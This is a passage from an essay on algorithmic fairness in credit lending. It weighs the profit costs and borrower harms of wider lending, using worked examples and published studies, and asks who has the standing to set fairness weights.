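None of these improvements changes the decision itself. Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the usual approach is too narrow. He calls it "formal algorithmic fairness" because researchers check only whether people are treated fairly at a single decision point and take the surrounding conditions as given. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores, for example, could carry forward the inequality of the schools they attended.

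Green recommends reducing both the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm the decision does to people it goes against. He thinks this offers a way out of the conflicts between fairness measures described earlier. Those conflicts disappear when groups repay loans at the same rate, and they matter less when being refused a loan does little harm.

A lender could do this by changing the loan. Suppose it starts with smaller loans, or agrees to new payment schedules before borrowers fall too far behind, and this reduces its loss on a default from $900 to $400. If a repaid loan still earns $100, the repayment probability needed for approval falls from 0.90 to 0.80. An applicant at 0.85, whom the lender would previously have approved only with the $50 bonus, now brings an expected profit of $25, so the lender would no longer sacrifice profit by making those 200 extra loans.

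Who benefits and who pays depends on how the loss falls to $400. If early help prevents losses, both lender and borrower gain. If a government guarantee pays the other $500, taxpayers bear the cost, and someone still has to decide whether wider lending is worth it. A smaller loan may also not cover what the borrower needs. Green is right that a frontier can leave out better options, as with the rides to court. But a bank cannot equalise wages or schooling by itself. Even after improving its loans as far as it can, it will still have to decide whether to lend to applicants just below the new threshold.

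### Where a real exchange begins

Laufer and colleagues work out how profitable a lender must be before equalising approval rates necessarily reduces its profit. In the earlier example, each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 in group A and 800 in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve those 1,700 people and earn $170,000. To equalise approval rates, it could refuse 100 reliable applicants from group A, which costs $10,000, or approve 100 people from group B who will default, which costs $90,000. The cheaper method leaves $160,000.

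Laufer and colleagues prove that any lender earning $160,000 or less could equalize approval rates without losing profit. A lender that earns more would have to give up some profit to do so. The lender in the earlier example approved 1,615 people who repaid and 85 who defaulted, so it earned only $85,000. They conclude that a firm cannot defend its disparities merely by saying that a tradeoff is mathematically inevitable.

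But they warn that the alternative may be impossible to find, since the calculation assumes someone can tell in advance who will repay. With realistic information, the conflict begins much sooner. Black and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited training data, there would be only one best model. A lender with that model would have no errors it could redistribute without a loss. It could approve more people from group B only by accepting some below the 0.90 threshold, each at an expected loss. Approval rates would match without such losses only if the same share of each group were above the threshold.

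Real lenders are somewhere in between. Suppose a lender's old scorecard approves 300 people from under-served areas, of whom 24 default, and the lender earns $6,000. With a better model, it approves 300 people, of whom 15 default, and earns $15,000. It can now also lend to the 200 applicants who score between 0.85 and 0.90, which reduces profit by $5,000. The lender then has 500 loans and a profit of $10,000, both higher than under the old scorecard.

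Defenders of the tradeoff will answer that the 200 loans still cost $5,000, because the lender could have used the better model without making them. Critics will answer that the lender had never been earning that money. Both are right, because defenders compare the new policy with the best available one, while critics compare it with what the lender was doing before. Once the lender has adopted the better model, however, lending to another 200 people, this time below 0.85, will reduce its profit on either comparison, unless new data or better loan terms move the frontier again.

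Even an improvement that requires no sacrifice involves a choice about values. The better model brought in an extra $9,000, and the lender could keep all of it, spend $5,000 on the 200 loans, or lend even more widely until its profit fell back to $6,000.

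## What wider lending costs lenders and borrowers

In the running example, 200 more loans cost the lender $5,000 and leave 25 borrowers in default. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia have estimated both effects from real credit records, and other researchers have modelled what happens to the borrowers afterwards.

### Separate thresholds for lower-income areas

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) used anonymous US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021. They called an area lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or below 80% of the state median if it was outside any metropolitan area. Among people who were up to date on their payments, 14.0% in lower-income areas and 7.8% elsewhere defaulted within two years, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind on an account.

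The researchers compared logistic regression, a long-established method of credit scoring, with XGBoost, a machine-learning method. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each designed to improve predictions for the cases that earlier trees predicted badly. The researchers trained each model on two years of records and tested it on a later two-year period, then repeated this until the tests covered 2004 to 2019. Neither model used people's location.

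They then imagined a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. In the data for 2014 and 2015, with a single profit-maximising threshold, XGBoost approved 91% of the people in higher-income areas who would repay but only 85% of those in lower-income areas. To close the gap, the researchers lowered the threshold only in lower-income areas, so nobody in a higher-income area lost a loan. In this respect the policy is more like the $50 bonus than the target share. The first two rows of the table give their results for the test years, and the other two are derived from those results.

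| Per 100 people in lower-income areas | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 58.6 | 68.2 |
| Would default, approved | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| All approved | 60.9 | 72.3 |
| Default rate | 3.8% | 5.7% |

The lender makes 11.4 more loans per 100 people, and 1.8 of those loans end in default. That is a default rate of about 16%, roughly four times the old rate.

Closing the gap cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit, which the researchers measured as repaid loans minus four times the number of defaults. This figure seems to conflict with the table. The new loans bring in more than five repayments for each default, and the lender needs only four to break even, so its profit should have risen slightly. The 0.6% suggests that the cost is small, but it shouldn't be treated as a precise estimate.

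The cost also depends on the kind of loan. Meursault and colleagues say that a lender with a typical portfolio of prime credit cards may need as many as six good accounts to make up for one default, while a subprime lender may need about three. The new loans in the table would make money if three good accounts offset one default, but lose money if it took six. With the $100 gain and $900 loss of the running example, the lender would lose about $58 per new loan, although a lender with those costs would have started from a stricter threshold.

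### Does a better model pay for the goal?

The researchers' main proposal is to introduce separate thresholds at the same time as a better model. In the 2025 journal version, Meursault and colleagues say the cost to lenders is "outweighed by the substantial gains from ML". The working paper supports a similar claim with figures, on a scale where 1,000 is the highest profit any policy achieved.

| | Profit |
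|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one threshold | just below 990 |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | just under 995 |
| XGBoost, one threshold | 1,000 |

A lender that adopts both the better model and the fairness goal ends up about five points ahead of where it started, and the gap in approvals between the two kinds of area falls from 7 percentage points to zero. Changing only the model would have put the lender about ten points ahead, so the fairness goal uses up roughly half the gain. A lender that already has the better model would lose about five points by adopting the goal.

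The Philadelphia Fed's publications emphasize different baselines. *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously?* compares the combined policy with existing models without a fairness goal, and profit rises on that comparison. Elsewhere, the bank says that advanced models reduce but don't eliminate the costs of a fairness goal. The second statement is the better guide for a board choosing a weight, because a board that can buy the better model can do so with or without the fairness goal.

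The first comparison is still useful to a regulator, who could ask for separate thresholds just as lenders upgrade their models, so that no lender's profit has to fall below last year's. This argument weakens as the upgrade becomes normal. Once every lender has the better model, competition may also push lenders to pass some of the gain on to borrowers through lower interest rates, leaving less to pay for the goal.

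The profit from upgrading the model does not compensate the borrowers who default. Under the combined policy, 1.8 more people in every 100 fail to repay a loan than under the better model alone.

### Cheap reductions and expensive equality

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared many ways of making a lending model fairer, using seven real credit datasets. It concluded that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. Methods that build fairness into training balanced fairness and profit well. The study is five years old, but it covers more datasets and methods than the Philadelphia study and, unlike much earlier research, measures profit.

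Which level is reasonable depends on the measure. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation, which requires the lender to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. They score it by averaging the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates. In the earlier example with 100 applicants from each kind of area, those gaps were 15 and 20 points, so the score is 17.5.

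A lender can lower this score by approving more applicants from under-served areas who will repay. Approving more applicants there who will default also lowers it, because that closes the first gap. Kozodoi and colleagues recognise that such a loan hurts the client, but under their score the extra default is still an improvement.

They are much less optimistic about demographic parity. They think requiring equal approval rates is usually unworkable in credit scoring because the model's performance could fall far enough to make the business unsustainable. As with the German credit results, fairness can cost the same lender a little or a lot, depending on how far the lender goes.

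### Who gains from better predictions

Older research had already found that machine learning improves credit scores. Meursault and colleagues cite 2019 work by Albanesi and Vamossy, who used deep learning to predict consumer default. That work included people who were already in default, whereas the Philadelphia researchers left them out. Including them makes a model look better because their outcomes are easy to predict. In the Philadelphia data, 93% of people already 90 days behind were also in default during the next two years.

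Meursault and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of US mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, which found that Black and Hispanic borrowers benefited less than others from more sophisticated scoring models. That study counted people as winners if the new model raised their scores. Meursault and colleagues object that a higher score does not help someone who then takes out a loan and defaults, so they count as winners only people who get a loan and repay it.

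Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, showed that a widely used credit score predicts default less precisely for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. They traced most of the difference to these borrowers' credit reports, which often contain little history, and more advanced prediction technology cannot fix that.

Suppose 100 applicants have so little credit history that each appears to have an 88% chance of repaying. In fact, 60 of them have a 95% chance and 40 have a 77.5% chance.

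| | Loans | Expected defaults | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 0.90 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Lower the threshold to 0.88 | 100 | 12 | −$2,000 |
| Learn to tell the applicants apart | 60 | 3 | $3,000 |

A lower threshold gets loans to the 60 reliable applicants, but only by lending to the other 40 as well. With better information, a lender could serve the 60 while avoiding the losses and most of the defaults. A lender without that information has to choose between the first two rows.

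Purdue University's *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* reports that credit models performed up to 20% worse for people with incomplete files, and proposes that lenders set thresholds according to how complete a file is. File completeness is a more direct measure of missing information than neighbourhood, since some people in poor areas have long credit histories and some in rich areas have none. But changing the threshold still cannot separate the 60 from the 40.

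### When a loan harms the borrower

Of every 100 people in the Philadelphia study, the extra loans go to 9.6 who would otherwise have gone without and who repay, and to 1.8 who default. Residents as a group gain unless the harm from a default is more than about 5.3 times the benefit of a repaid loan.

In the model of Liu and colleagues, a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points, only twice the 75 points that a repaid loan adds. The extra lending in the Philadelphia study would therefore raise the average score in lower-income areas by about 4.5 points, counting residents who got no loan.

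But the effect reverses if lending goes far enough. For someone with a chance p of repaying, the expected change in score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

Suppose a group has 100 members, with 20 at each of five levels of risk, and a lender works down from the safest.

| Lowest chance of repaying approved | Loans | Expected change for each borrower just added | Change in the group's average score |
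|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | +30 | +16.5 |
| 0.7 | 60 | +7.5 | +18 |
| 0.6 | 80 | −15 | +15 |
| 0.3 | 100 | −82.5 | −1.5 |

A profit-maximising lender with a threshold of 0.8 would stop at 40 loans. Making 60 loans raises the group's average score further. At 80 loans the average is lower than at the profit-maximising 40, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100 loans the average falls below where it started, which they call active harm.

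A fairness rule can push a lender too far down this table. If 80% of the other group qualify for loans, demographic parity could require 80 loans in this group. The risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because equalising approval rates by refusing people in the larger group would sacrifice many profitable loans. The lender therefore mostly adjusts its lending to the smaller group.

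Equal opportunity can be more cautious than demographic parity, but Liu and colleagues prove that neither rule is always safer. In some cases, equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps it. In others, equal opportunity leads the lender to make fewer loans to that group than it would for profit alone.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested the rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, no policy lowered the average. A bank facing such large losses starts from a strict threshold, so it can lend to many more people before the loans begin to do harm.

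In the running example, there is also room to widen lending before borrowers' expected scores fall. The 200 borrowers whom the $50 bonus brings in have an average repayment chance of 0.875, so their scores rise by about 47 points on average, although 25 of them default and lose 150 points each. The bonus would have to exceed about $233 before the last borrower approved could expect a lower score.

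Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender could raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a fixed limit on lost profit, instead of equalising a rate. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $400, the lender in the table could go from 40 loans to 60 by giving up $1,000 in profit. Even with a higher limit it would stop at 60, because more lending would lower the average score. A bonus paid for every loan has no such stopping point. Raising the average score requires the lender to know how loans affect borrowers, which is harder to learn than whether they repay.

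Underestimating a group's ability to repay can strengthen the case for wider lending. The bank starts out lending the group too little, so a fairness rule can increase lending further before it does harm. An overestimate would have the opposite effect.

### Refusals and second loans

In the model of Liu and colleagues, a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. They say that a declined application may lower it in reality, but by little compared with a default. If a refusal lowered the score by 50 points, an applicant would need more than about a 44% chance of repaying, instead of 67%, for a loan to be the better outcome.

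Valdrighi and colleagues use that 50-point penalty in some of their tests and ask what happens when the same people apply again. Suppose an applicant has an 89% chance of repaying, so a loan to her costs the lender $10 on average. If she repays, her chance rises to 93% and a second loan earns an expected $30. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time. Since she has an 89% chance of getting the second loan, it is worth an average of $26.70 to the lender, which more than covers the $10 loss on the first. If the lender had refused her at the start, it would have had no reason to lend to her later.

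Using the 2003 scores, they found that a small weight on fairness can be worse than a larger one for both the lender and Black applicants. The weight ran from 0 to 1, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, and the fairness aim was to reduce refusals in the worse-off group. With the same 75-point gain and 150-point loss as before, for every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was at least as good for both the lender and Black applicants, and better for one of them. That threshold fell to about 0.09 if a repaid loan raised scores by only 37.5 points, and rose to about 0.27 if it raised them by 150.

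This comparison counts the lender's results only in the second round, so it leaves out losses on the first loans. Counting them would narrow the range of weights that are too small. In this set-up, where Black applicants make up 12% of the population, a weight of 0.19 equals a bonus of nearly twice what the lender earns on a repaid loan. The last borrower approved then has about an even chance of repaying and can expect to lose 37.5 points. For that borrower, the loan is better than a refusal only because the model subtracts 50 points for a refusal.

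The way the lender closes the gap also matters. When it aimed for equal refusal rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants and turned away people who would have become better customers. White applicants were the large majority, and the lender's later results were best when it put no weight on fairness.

A lender can appear to benefit because its borrowers are worse off. In an extreme test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repaying never raised a credit score and defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. Under these assumptions, wider lending made Black applicants less likely to repay in future. But the lender's accuracy improved, because people whose scores had fallen sharply were easier to refuse correctly. A measure based on the lender's profits and losses from its loans did not improve, which is another reason not to judge lending by accuracy.

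Both models stop after one round of changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that alter what they predict, connects Liu and colleagues' model to the question of where repeated rounds would settle. It notes that an effect that looks positive at first can turn out negative later.

### What past loans cannot show

Almost all of these figures come from simulations of loans that were never made. To estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, Meursault and colleagues assume that people would treat a new loan as they treated the accounts they already had. But a new loan adds a monthly payment, which could push some reliable people into default. Their records don't include income or savings, and their generic loan has no interest rate, so a borrower approved on very expensive terms counts as a winner as long as she repays.

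Their data may also miss many of the people wider lending is meant to reach. Everyone in the sample had a credit file, and the researchers removed people whose files appeared only intermittently. They pooled customers from many lenders and caution that a single lender might see different results. In a presentation of the work, Meursault and colleagues added that the long-term effects of separate thresholds are hard to evaluate.

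A lender's own records have a different gap, since they leave out everyone it refused. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, call this survival bias and find that models trained under it tend to be slightly less accurate. They also find that the model with the lowest social cost need not be much less accurate than the alternatives. But as the Philadelphia figures show, how much a small change in who gets a loan affects profit can depend on what a default costs.

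The effects on borrowers are even less certain. The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and a credit score is weak evidence of whether a loan paid for a useful car or led to a court case. To measure these effects, researchers need to compare people who received a loan with similar people who did not.

Some lenders outside the United States have made that possible. Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts* summarises a study based on three microcredit experiments, in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia, which randomised loan approvals among applicants near the lender's threshold. The researchers measured the lenders' profits from repayment records and the borrowers' incomes from surveys. Results from small loans in those countries may not apply to American credit cards or mortgages, but the same method would work. The lender in the running example could approve a random half of the 200 applicants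 between 0.85 and 0.90 and follow both halves for several years. It estimates that the loans would cost it about $2,500, and it would learn whether its estimates were right and whether the borrowers were better off.

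## Who has the standing to set the weights

Such a trial would show more clearly what 200 extra loans cost and whether they help borrowers, but not who may decide that the result is worth $5,000. The lender has a claim to decide, and so do the engineers who build its system, experts in ethics, the state, and the people who apply for loans or pay for them.

### The lender and its investors

The lender can claim standing to set the weights because it bears the losses. If the 200 loans lose $5,000, the money comes out of its profit, and a business may ordinarily decide how to spend its own money. It also knows its costs better than an outsider does, and it has a reason to correct mistakes that lose it money.

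The managers who choose the bonus are mostly spending investors' money, but companies address this by giving shareholders votes in proportion to their shares. An investor who owns 40% of the lender bears $2,000 of the loss and has 40% of the votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, see shareholder voting as one case of a general principle that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it.

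That principle also limits the lender's claim, because other people have a stake too. Of the 200 new borrowers, 25 default. If the lender raises its charges to recover the $5,000, its other customers pay for the bonus. Yet Wong points out in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that private organisations answer directly to their shareholders and at most indirectly to everyone else. The lender's claim is most convincing for losses its investors bear.

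### Engineers and ethicists

Engineers often set the weight before anyone else considers it. A program needs a value for every setting, so somebody types one in or leaves the default. Engineers also notice things that a board would miss, such as a weight that looks large or small only because of its units. If the board gives no instructions, engineers have to use their own judgement.

Nobody has authorised engineers to choose between other people's interests. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) ask who gets to define what is fair, and doubt that researchers alone are the best people to do so. They cite a finding that many machine-learning practitioners are disconnected from the institutions that use their systems. An engineer might not know, for instance, that the only other lender in a neighbourhood charges 100% interest.

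Experts in ethics can tell a board that its claim to favour under-served areas is inconsistent with its officers applying a λ of −$30. John Stuart Mill went further and proposed extra votes for educated people, partly because he thought them better able to take an impartial view. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this, arguing that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. An economist may know better than an applicant how likely she is to default, but not how much owning a van matters to her.

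Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people might have more votes where everyone wants the same thing and only information differs. Forecasting defaults comes close to this case, since a default hurts both lender and borrower. But a higher λ helps some people at the expense of others. Experts may therefore offer reasons to persuade the people who choose λ, but their own votes should not count for more.

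### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature can claim to act for everyone, including people who have never applied for a loan. It can also bind all lenders at once, which removes the risk that a lender that raises its charges to pay for the bonus will lose customers to a rival that offers no bonus.

The state, however, is slow to act, while a lender can change λ in an afternoon. Wong notes that legislation is often difficult to change, and that algorithms can create new kinds of discrimination that do not depend on familiar traits such as race or gender. Governments also change policy, as the US did with its lending rules in 2026.

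Staszewski (2012) argues that elections do not hold officials to account for specific decisions and almost certainly never will, although officials often claim authority for a particular policy because voters can remove them. A voter who cares about lending also cares about taxes and schools, and has one vote to cover all of them. If he is right, a regulator that sets λ needs some basis for its authority other than the last election, such as good public reasons and a real chance for people to challenge its decision.

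A regulator can also have the authority to set the weights and not use it, which is Bambauer and Zarsky's complaint about AI guidelines. If it tells lenders only to be accurate and fair, whoever writes the code chooses λ.

### The people affected

Applicants and customers have the most at stake, but they are not a single party with a single view.

| People affected by the $50 bonus | What happens to them |
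|---|---|
| 175 new borrowers who repay | They get loans they would otherwise not have had |
| 25 new borrowers who default | They are left with debts they cannot pay and worse credit records |
| 600 applicants from well-served areas with similar chances of repaying | The lender refuses them with or without the bonus, but now approves similar people elsewhere |
| Existing customers | They pay more if the lender passes on the $5,000 |

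These people's answers depend on when they are asked. Before the lender makes the loans, nobody knows which of the 200 borrowers will default. They all face similar risks, and anyone who dislikes the risk can turn the loan down. Two years later, the 25 who defaulted may wish the lender had refused them.

According to the all-affected principle, which Wong takes from democratic theory, people significantly affected by a decision should take part in making it, directly or through representatives. Wong also cites philosophers who argue that it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a significant risk on people without their consent. But a consent requirement is hard to apply to a policy that covers thousands of people. If everyone in the table had a veto, the lender could neither adopt the bonus nor reject it.

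A vote avoids the veto, but equal votes can let many people with little at stake outvote a few with a lot. Suppose the lender would charge 1,000 existing customers $5 each to pay for the 200 loans. If everyone votes for their own interests, the bonus loses by 1,000 votes to 200. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would weight each vote by how much the voter stands to gain or lose. Weighted in dollars, the customers' votes would total 5,000, and the bonus would win if a loan were worth more than $25 to each applicant.

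They prove that, when people vote for their own interests, weighted votes of this kind produce the same ranking of policies as a social welfare function, including one that gives priority to people who have less. The method also prevents the cycles that can occur in majority voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

But to weight the votes, somebody must first decide how much a loan is worth to an applicant compared with $5 to a customer, and λ is largely that same judgement. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option they prefer, so we still learn something from a vote. That is a good answer for many public decisions, but it helps less with the bonus, because we can easily guess how applicants and customers would vote, and so the weights on their votes almost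 determine the result.

The 600 refused applicants are a harder case because they have nothing material at stake and so would get no vote, although they are the people with a complaint about unequal treatment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by how well people's lives go, not just by money, so unequal treatment could count as a harm, but someone would have to decide how large a harm it is.

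Angell and Huseby also start from the all-affected principle, which they trace to personal autonomy. They think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes faces serious objections, and they defend a rival criterion. So people who agree that everyone affected should have a say can still disagree about how much say each person should have.

When people cannot represent their own interests, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give those people's share of power to the trustee most likely to understand those interests. People who would apply for loans next year if the lender advertised in their area are in a similar position, because they are not there to speak for themselves. A local debt-advice charity might represent them better than the lender, since it also sees what happens after a default.

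Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create new injustices, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt the demand. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. A lender could keep the cost of participation down by consulting people on λ every few years rather than on every loan.

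### Reasons that other people could accept

Since none of these parties has an indisputable claim to set the weights, some philosophers ask how whoever sets them must justify the choice. One answer is public reason, an ideal associated with John Rawls. Because people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, those who make rules for others should defend them with reasons that any reasonable person could accept. Wong notes that Binns has applied this ideal to accountability for algorithms.

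A lender could justify the bonus by saying that the area has few other lenders and that seven in eight of the new borrowers are likely to repay. It could not justify the bonus by saying that God favours the poor, because many reasonable people would not accept that premise. The same standard applies to complaints, so an applicant could not object merely that the lender had stopped favouring people of his religion.

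Public reason is more useful for ruling out bad arguments than for choosing a number. Two lenders could use the same facts about access to credit to defend different bonuses, one of $30 and the other of $70. How far the ideal applies to private companies is also disputed, since philosophers developed it mainly for laws that people must obey.

Wong prefers a framework called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for health care. No country can pay for every useful treatment, and people disagree about which treatments should come first. Daniels and Sabin therefore ask when a patient who is refused a treatment has sufficient reason to accept the refusal as fair, even if she thinks it mistaken. They answer with four conditions on how the insurer or health authority decides, and Wong adapts these conditions to algorithms.

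| Condition | What it would require of a lender with a $50 bonus |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish the bonus and the reasons for it |
| Relevance | Give reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and involve a wide range of affected people to test them |
| Revision and appeals | Let people challenge the bonus, and change it if new evidence or arguments justify that |
| Regulation | Submit to public regulation that enforces the other three conditions |

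Wong adds that the lender's policy is legitimate only if the lender explains in plain language which groups gain and which lose. Northpointe partly met the publicity condition when it explained, after ProPublica's criticism, which measure of fairness COMPAS satisfied. The explanation clarified what the dispute was about, though it did not show that Northpointe had picked the right measure.

The relevance condition is the weakest, because it depends on who counts as fair-minded. Daniels and Sabin compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a better game, but a lender and an applicant may not agree on what lending is for. Gabriele Badano, whose critique Wong largely adopts, would instead have decision-makers look for the policy most acceptable to those who find it least acceptable.

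Badano's test compares individual complaints and ignores totals. An existing customer who pays $5 more has a weak complaint compared with an applicant who loses the chance of a loan, even though there are 1,000 such customers. The $50 bonus therefore seems easy to defend to them. The target share is harder to defend to the applicant who is refused at 92% because of it. But the strongest complaint may come from a borrower who defaults and ends up in court, and the test provides no way to weigh that against a refusal. Wong concedes that it cannot by itself decide between competing claims.

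The framework also demands a lot of the people who take part. Wong worries that it could exclude people who do not speak like trained debaters, and suggests making room for stories and other ways of speaking. A poll would be easier, but he thinks adding up preferences is not enough, because participants never have to answer each other's reasons. The fourth condition also gives the state a role again, since a private lender has little reason to accept the other three unless someone enforces them.

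### Letting technicians draw the frontier

In a popular compromise, technicians calculate the best available tradeoffs and someone with authority chooses among them. Gupta and colleagues take this approach. They say that the lender, applicants and regulators should see the options and choose together, and that their method is not meant to prescribe a single best policy.

This arrangement is attractive because people decide only what they are qualified to decide. Engineers do not have to judge what a first loan is worth, and the board does not have to understand how to train a model. It also fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's distinction between having knowledge and having a right to decide. But the engineers' half of the work includes several value judgements.

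Whoever charts the tradeoffs has to choose what to put on the axes. Wong reports computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point about COMPAS that different measures of fairness serve different people's interests. Judges want to know how often people rated high-risk reoffend, while defendants fear being wrongly rated high-risk. In lending, investors watch the default rate, and reliable applicants care about the true positive rate. A chart that shows only one of these measures leaves out somebody's main concern.

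The people who set the weights also choose the groups. For example, a lender with $5,000 to spend could offer a bonus either for loans to under-served areas or for loans to first-time borrowers.

| | Area bonus | First-loan bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the lender | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra loans in under-served areas | 200 | 90 |
| Extra loans to first-time borrowers | 60 | 200 |

If the analyst plots cost against loans in under-served areas, the first-loan bonus looks like a mistake because it buys 90 of those loans for the price of 200. The analyst will leave it off the frontier, and the board will never see it. If the analyst plots first-time borrowers instead, the area bonus is left off. Either way, the analyst has made the main decision by choosing what to plot, even though the board can choose freely from the options it sees.

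*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how, when fairness and accuracy are measured in different ways, a policymaker who cares about fairness may choose a model even though another is more accurate for both groups. An analyst who kept only the most accurate models would have discarded the model the policymaker prefers. The "selective labels" of the title are outcomes known only for approved applicants, so the frontier is an estimate, and a chart that shows it as a single line hides the uncertainty.

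The wording of the options can matter as much as the calculation. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on mortgages, hiring, medical insurance and prison sentences. The hiring questions used hair colour as a stand-in for bias, and the options ranged from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that had no favouritism but was highly incorrect. After a pilot, the researchers removed the "no preference" option to encourage people to choose.

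The survey's scale set fairness against accuracy, so it showed which one people would sacrifice if they had to. But it gave respondents no way to agree with Cofone that removing bias can make decisions more accurate. Many participants did see unfair results as failures of accuracy, which is hard to express on such a scale. In three of the four settings, participants also significantly preferred a human decision to an automated one, an option that a frontier of algorithms does not include.

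Jung and colleagues ask people whether one particular person should be treated at least as well as another, because they do not want people simply to vote on existing definitions of fairness. But their method has two settings that limit how far the final model may depart from the answers, so whoever adjusts those settings decides how much the answers count.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the frontier shows the right things. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that we should examine the organisations and politics around it. A board that looked only at approval rates could not distinguish between two lenders that approve the same share of applicants but treat borrowers very differently once they miss a payment.

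The division of labour is still useful despite these problems, but the people with authority should choose the groups and measures before the technicians start, and should be able to ask them for another chart. That takes longer, and technicians will still make many small choices that nobody reviews. A practical safeguard is to ask for several frontiers, drawn with different groups and measures, and to look closely at any policy that appears on some but not others.

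### Setting the range, choosing the weight and contesting it

The rival claims conflict less if the power over the weights can be divided. One party can set the range of permitted weights, another can choose a weight within it, and others can contest the choice. For example, a legislature might allow any bonus up to $70, and a lender might choose $50. An applicant could then argue that the lender had ignored evidence about defaults.

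Each claim supports some of these powers better than others. The lender's financial stake justifies letting it choose within the range, but not letting it decide how much risk it may impose on others. The state's slowness matters less if the state sets only a range, because a range can stay sensible while default rates change. The wider the range, the more the lender decides. A range of $48 to $52 leaves it almost no choice, while one from −$100 to $100 leaves it almost the whole decision.

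A public agency, such as the public defender's office that might offer rides to court, needs a different arrangement from a private lender.

| | Private lender | Public defender's office |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money it spends | Investors', and perhaps customers' | Taxpayers' |
| Who could set the range | Legislature or regulator | Legislature, through the law and the budget |
| Who could choose within it | Managers, answerable to shareholders | Officials, answerable to elected politicians |
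| Who could contest the choice | Applicants, customers and regulators | Clients, courts and voters |

The office has no money of its own at stake, so it cannot use the lender's main argument for discretion. Its clients also cannot afford another lawyer, whereas a refused loan applicant can at least try another bank. Officials therefore owe the public a fuller explanation than bank managers do. Competition does not make lenders fully accountable either, because it mainly protects customers a bank wants to keep. A refused applicant cannot punish the bank by leaving, as an existing customer can.

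US government agencies already face two checks, which *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* describes for the president's administration. Courts can set aside actions that are "arbitrary" or otherwise unlawful, and politicians risk public criticism or defeat at the next election. If Staszewski is right about elections, the main checks on a particular weight are the courts and the reasons that agencies give. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) would add citizens' assemblies and a power of control separate from the executive.

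For private companies, *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* proposes building in "contestability", meaning that a system of governance both allows public challenges and responds to them. Responding is the harder requirement. A lender that reads every complaint about its bonus but never changes anything has allowed challenges without responding to them. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, argue that the public needs adequate standing in court, access to company documents, and a chance to dispute both the documents and the judgements of whichever body reviews them.

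Explanations alone may not be enough. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk studies two common ways for governments to explain their algorithms, which are publishing how the system works and telling someone what would have changed the result. She argues that both leave people dependent on experts and officials in troubling ways. In lending, an applicant might learn from the second kind of explanation that she would have been approved with $2,000 less debt. That may help her next application, but it holds the threshold fixed and gives her no way to ask why it is 0.90 where she lives and 0.85 across the river.

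Appealing one refusal has the same limit, because an applicant who wins gets a loan but λ stays at $50 for everyone else. To contest the weight itself, she would need figures for the whole policy and a body outside the lender with the power to make the lender choose the weight again.

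## What the law lets a lender weigh

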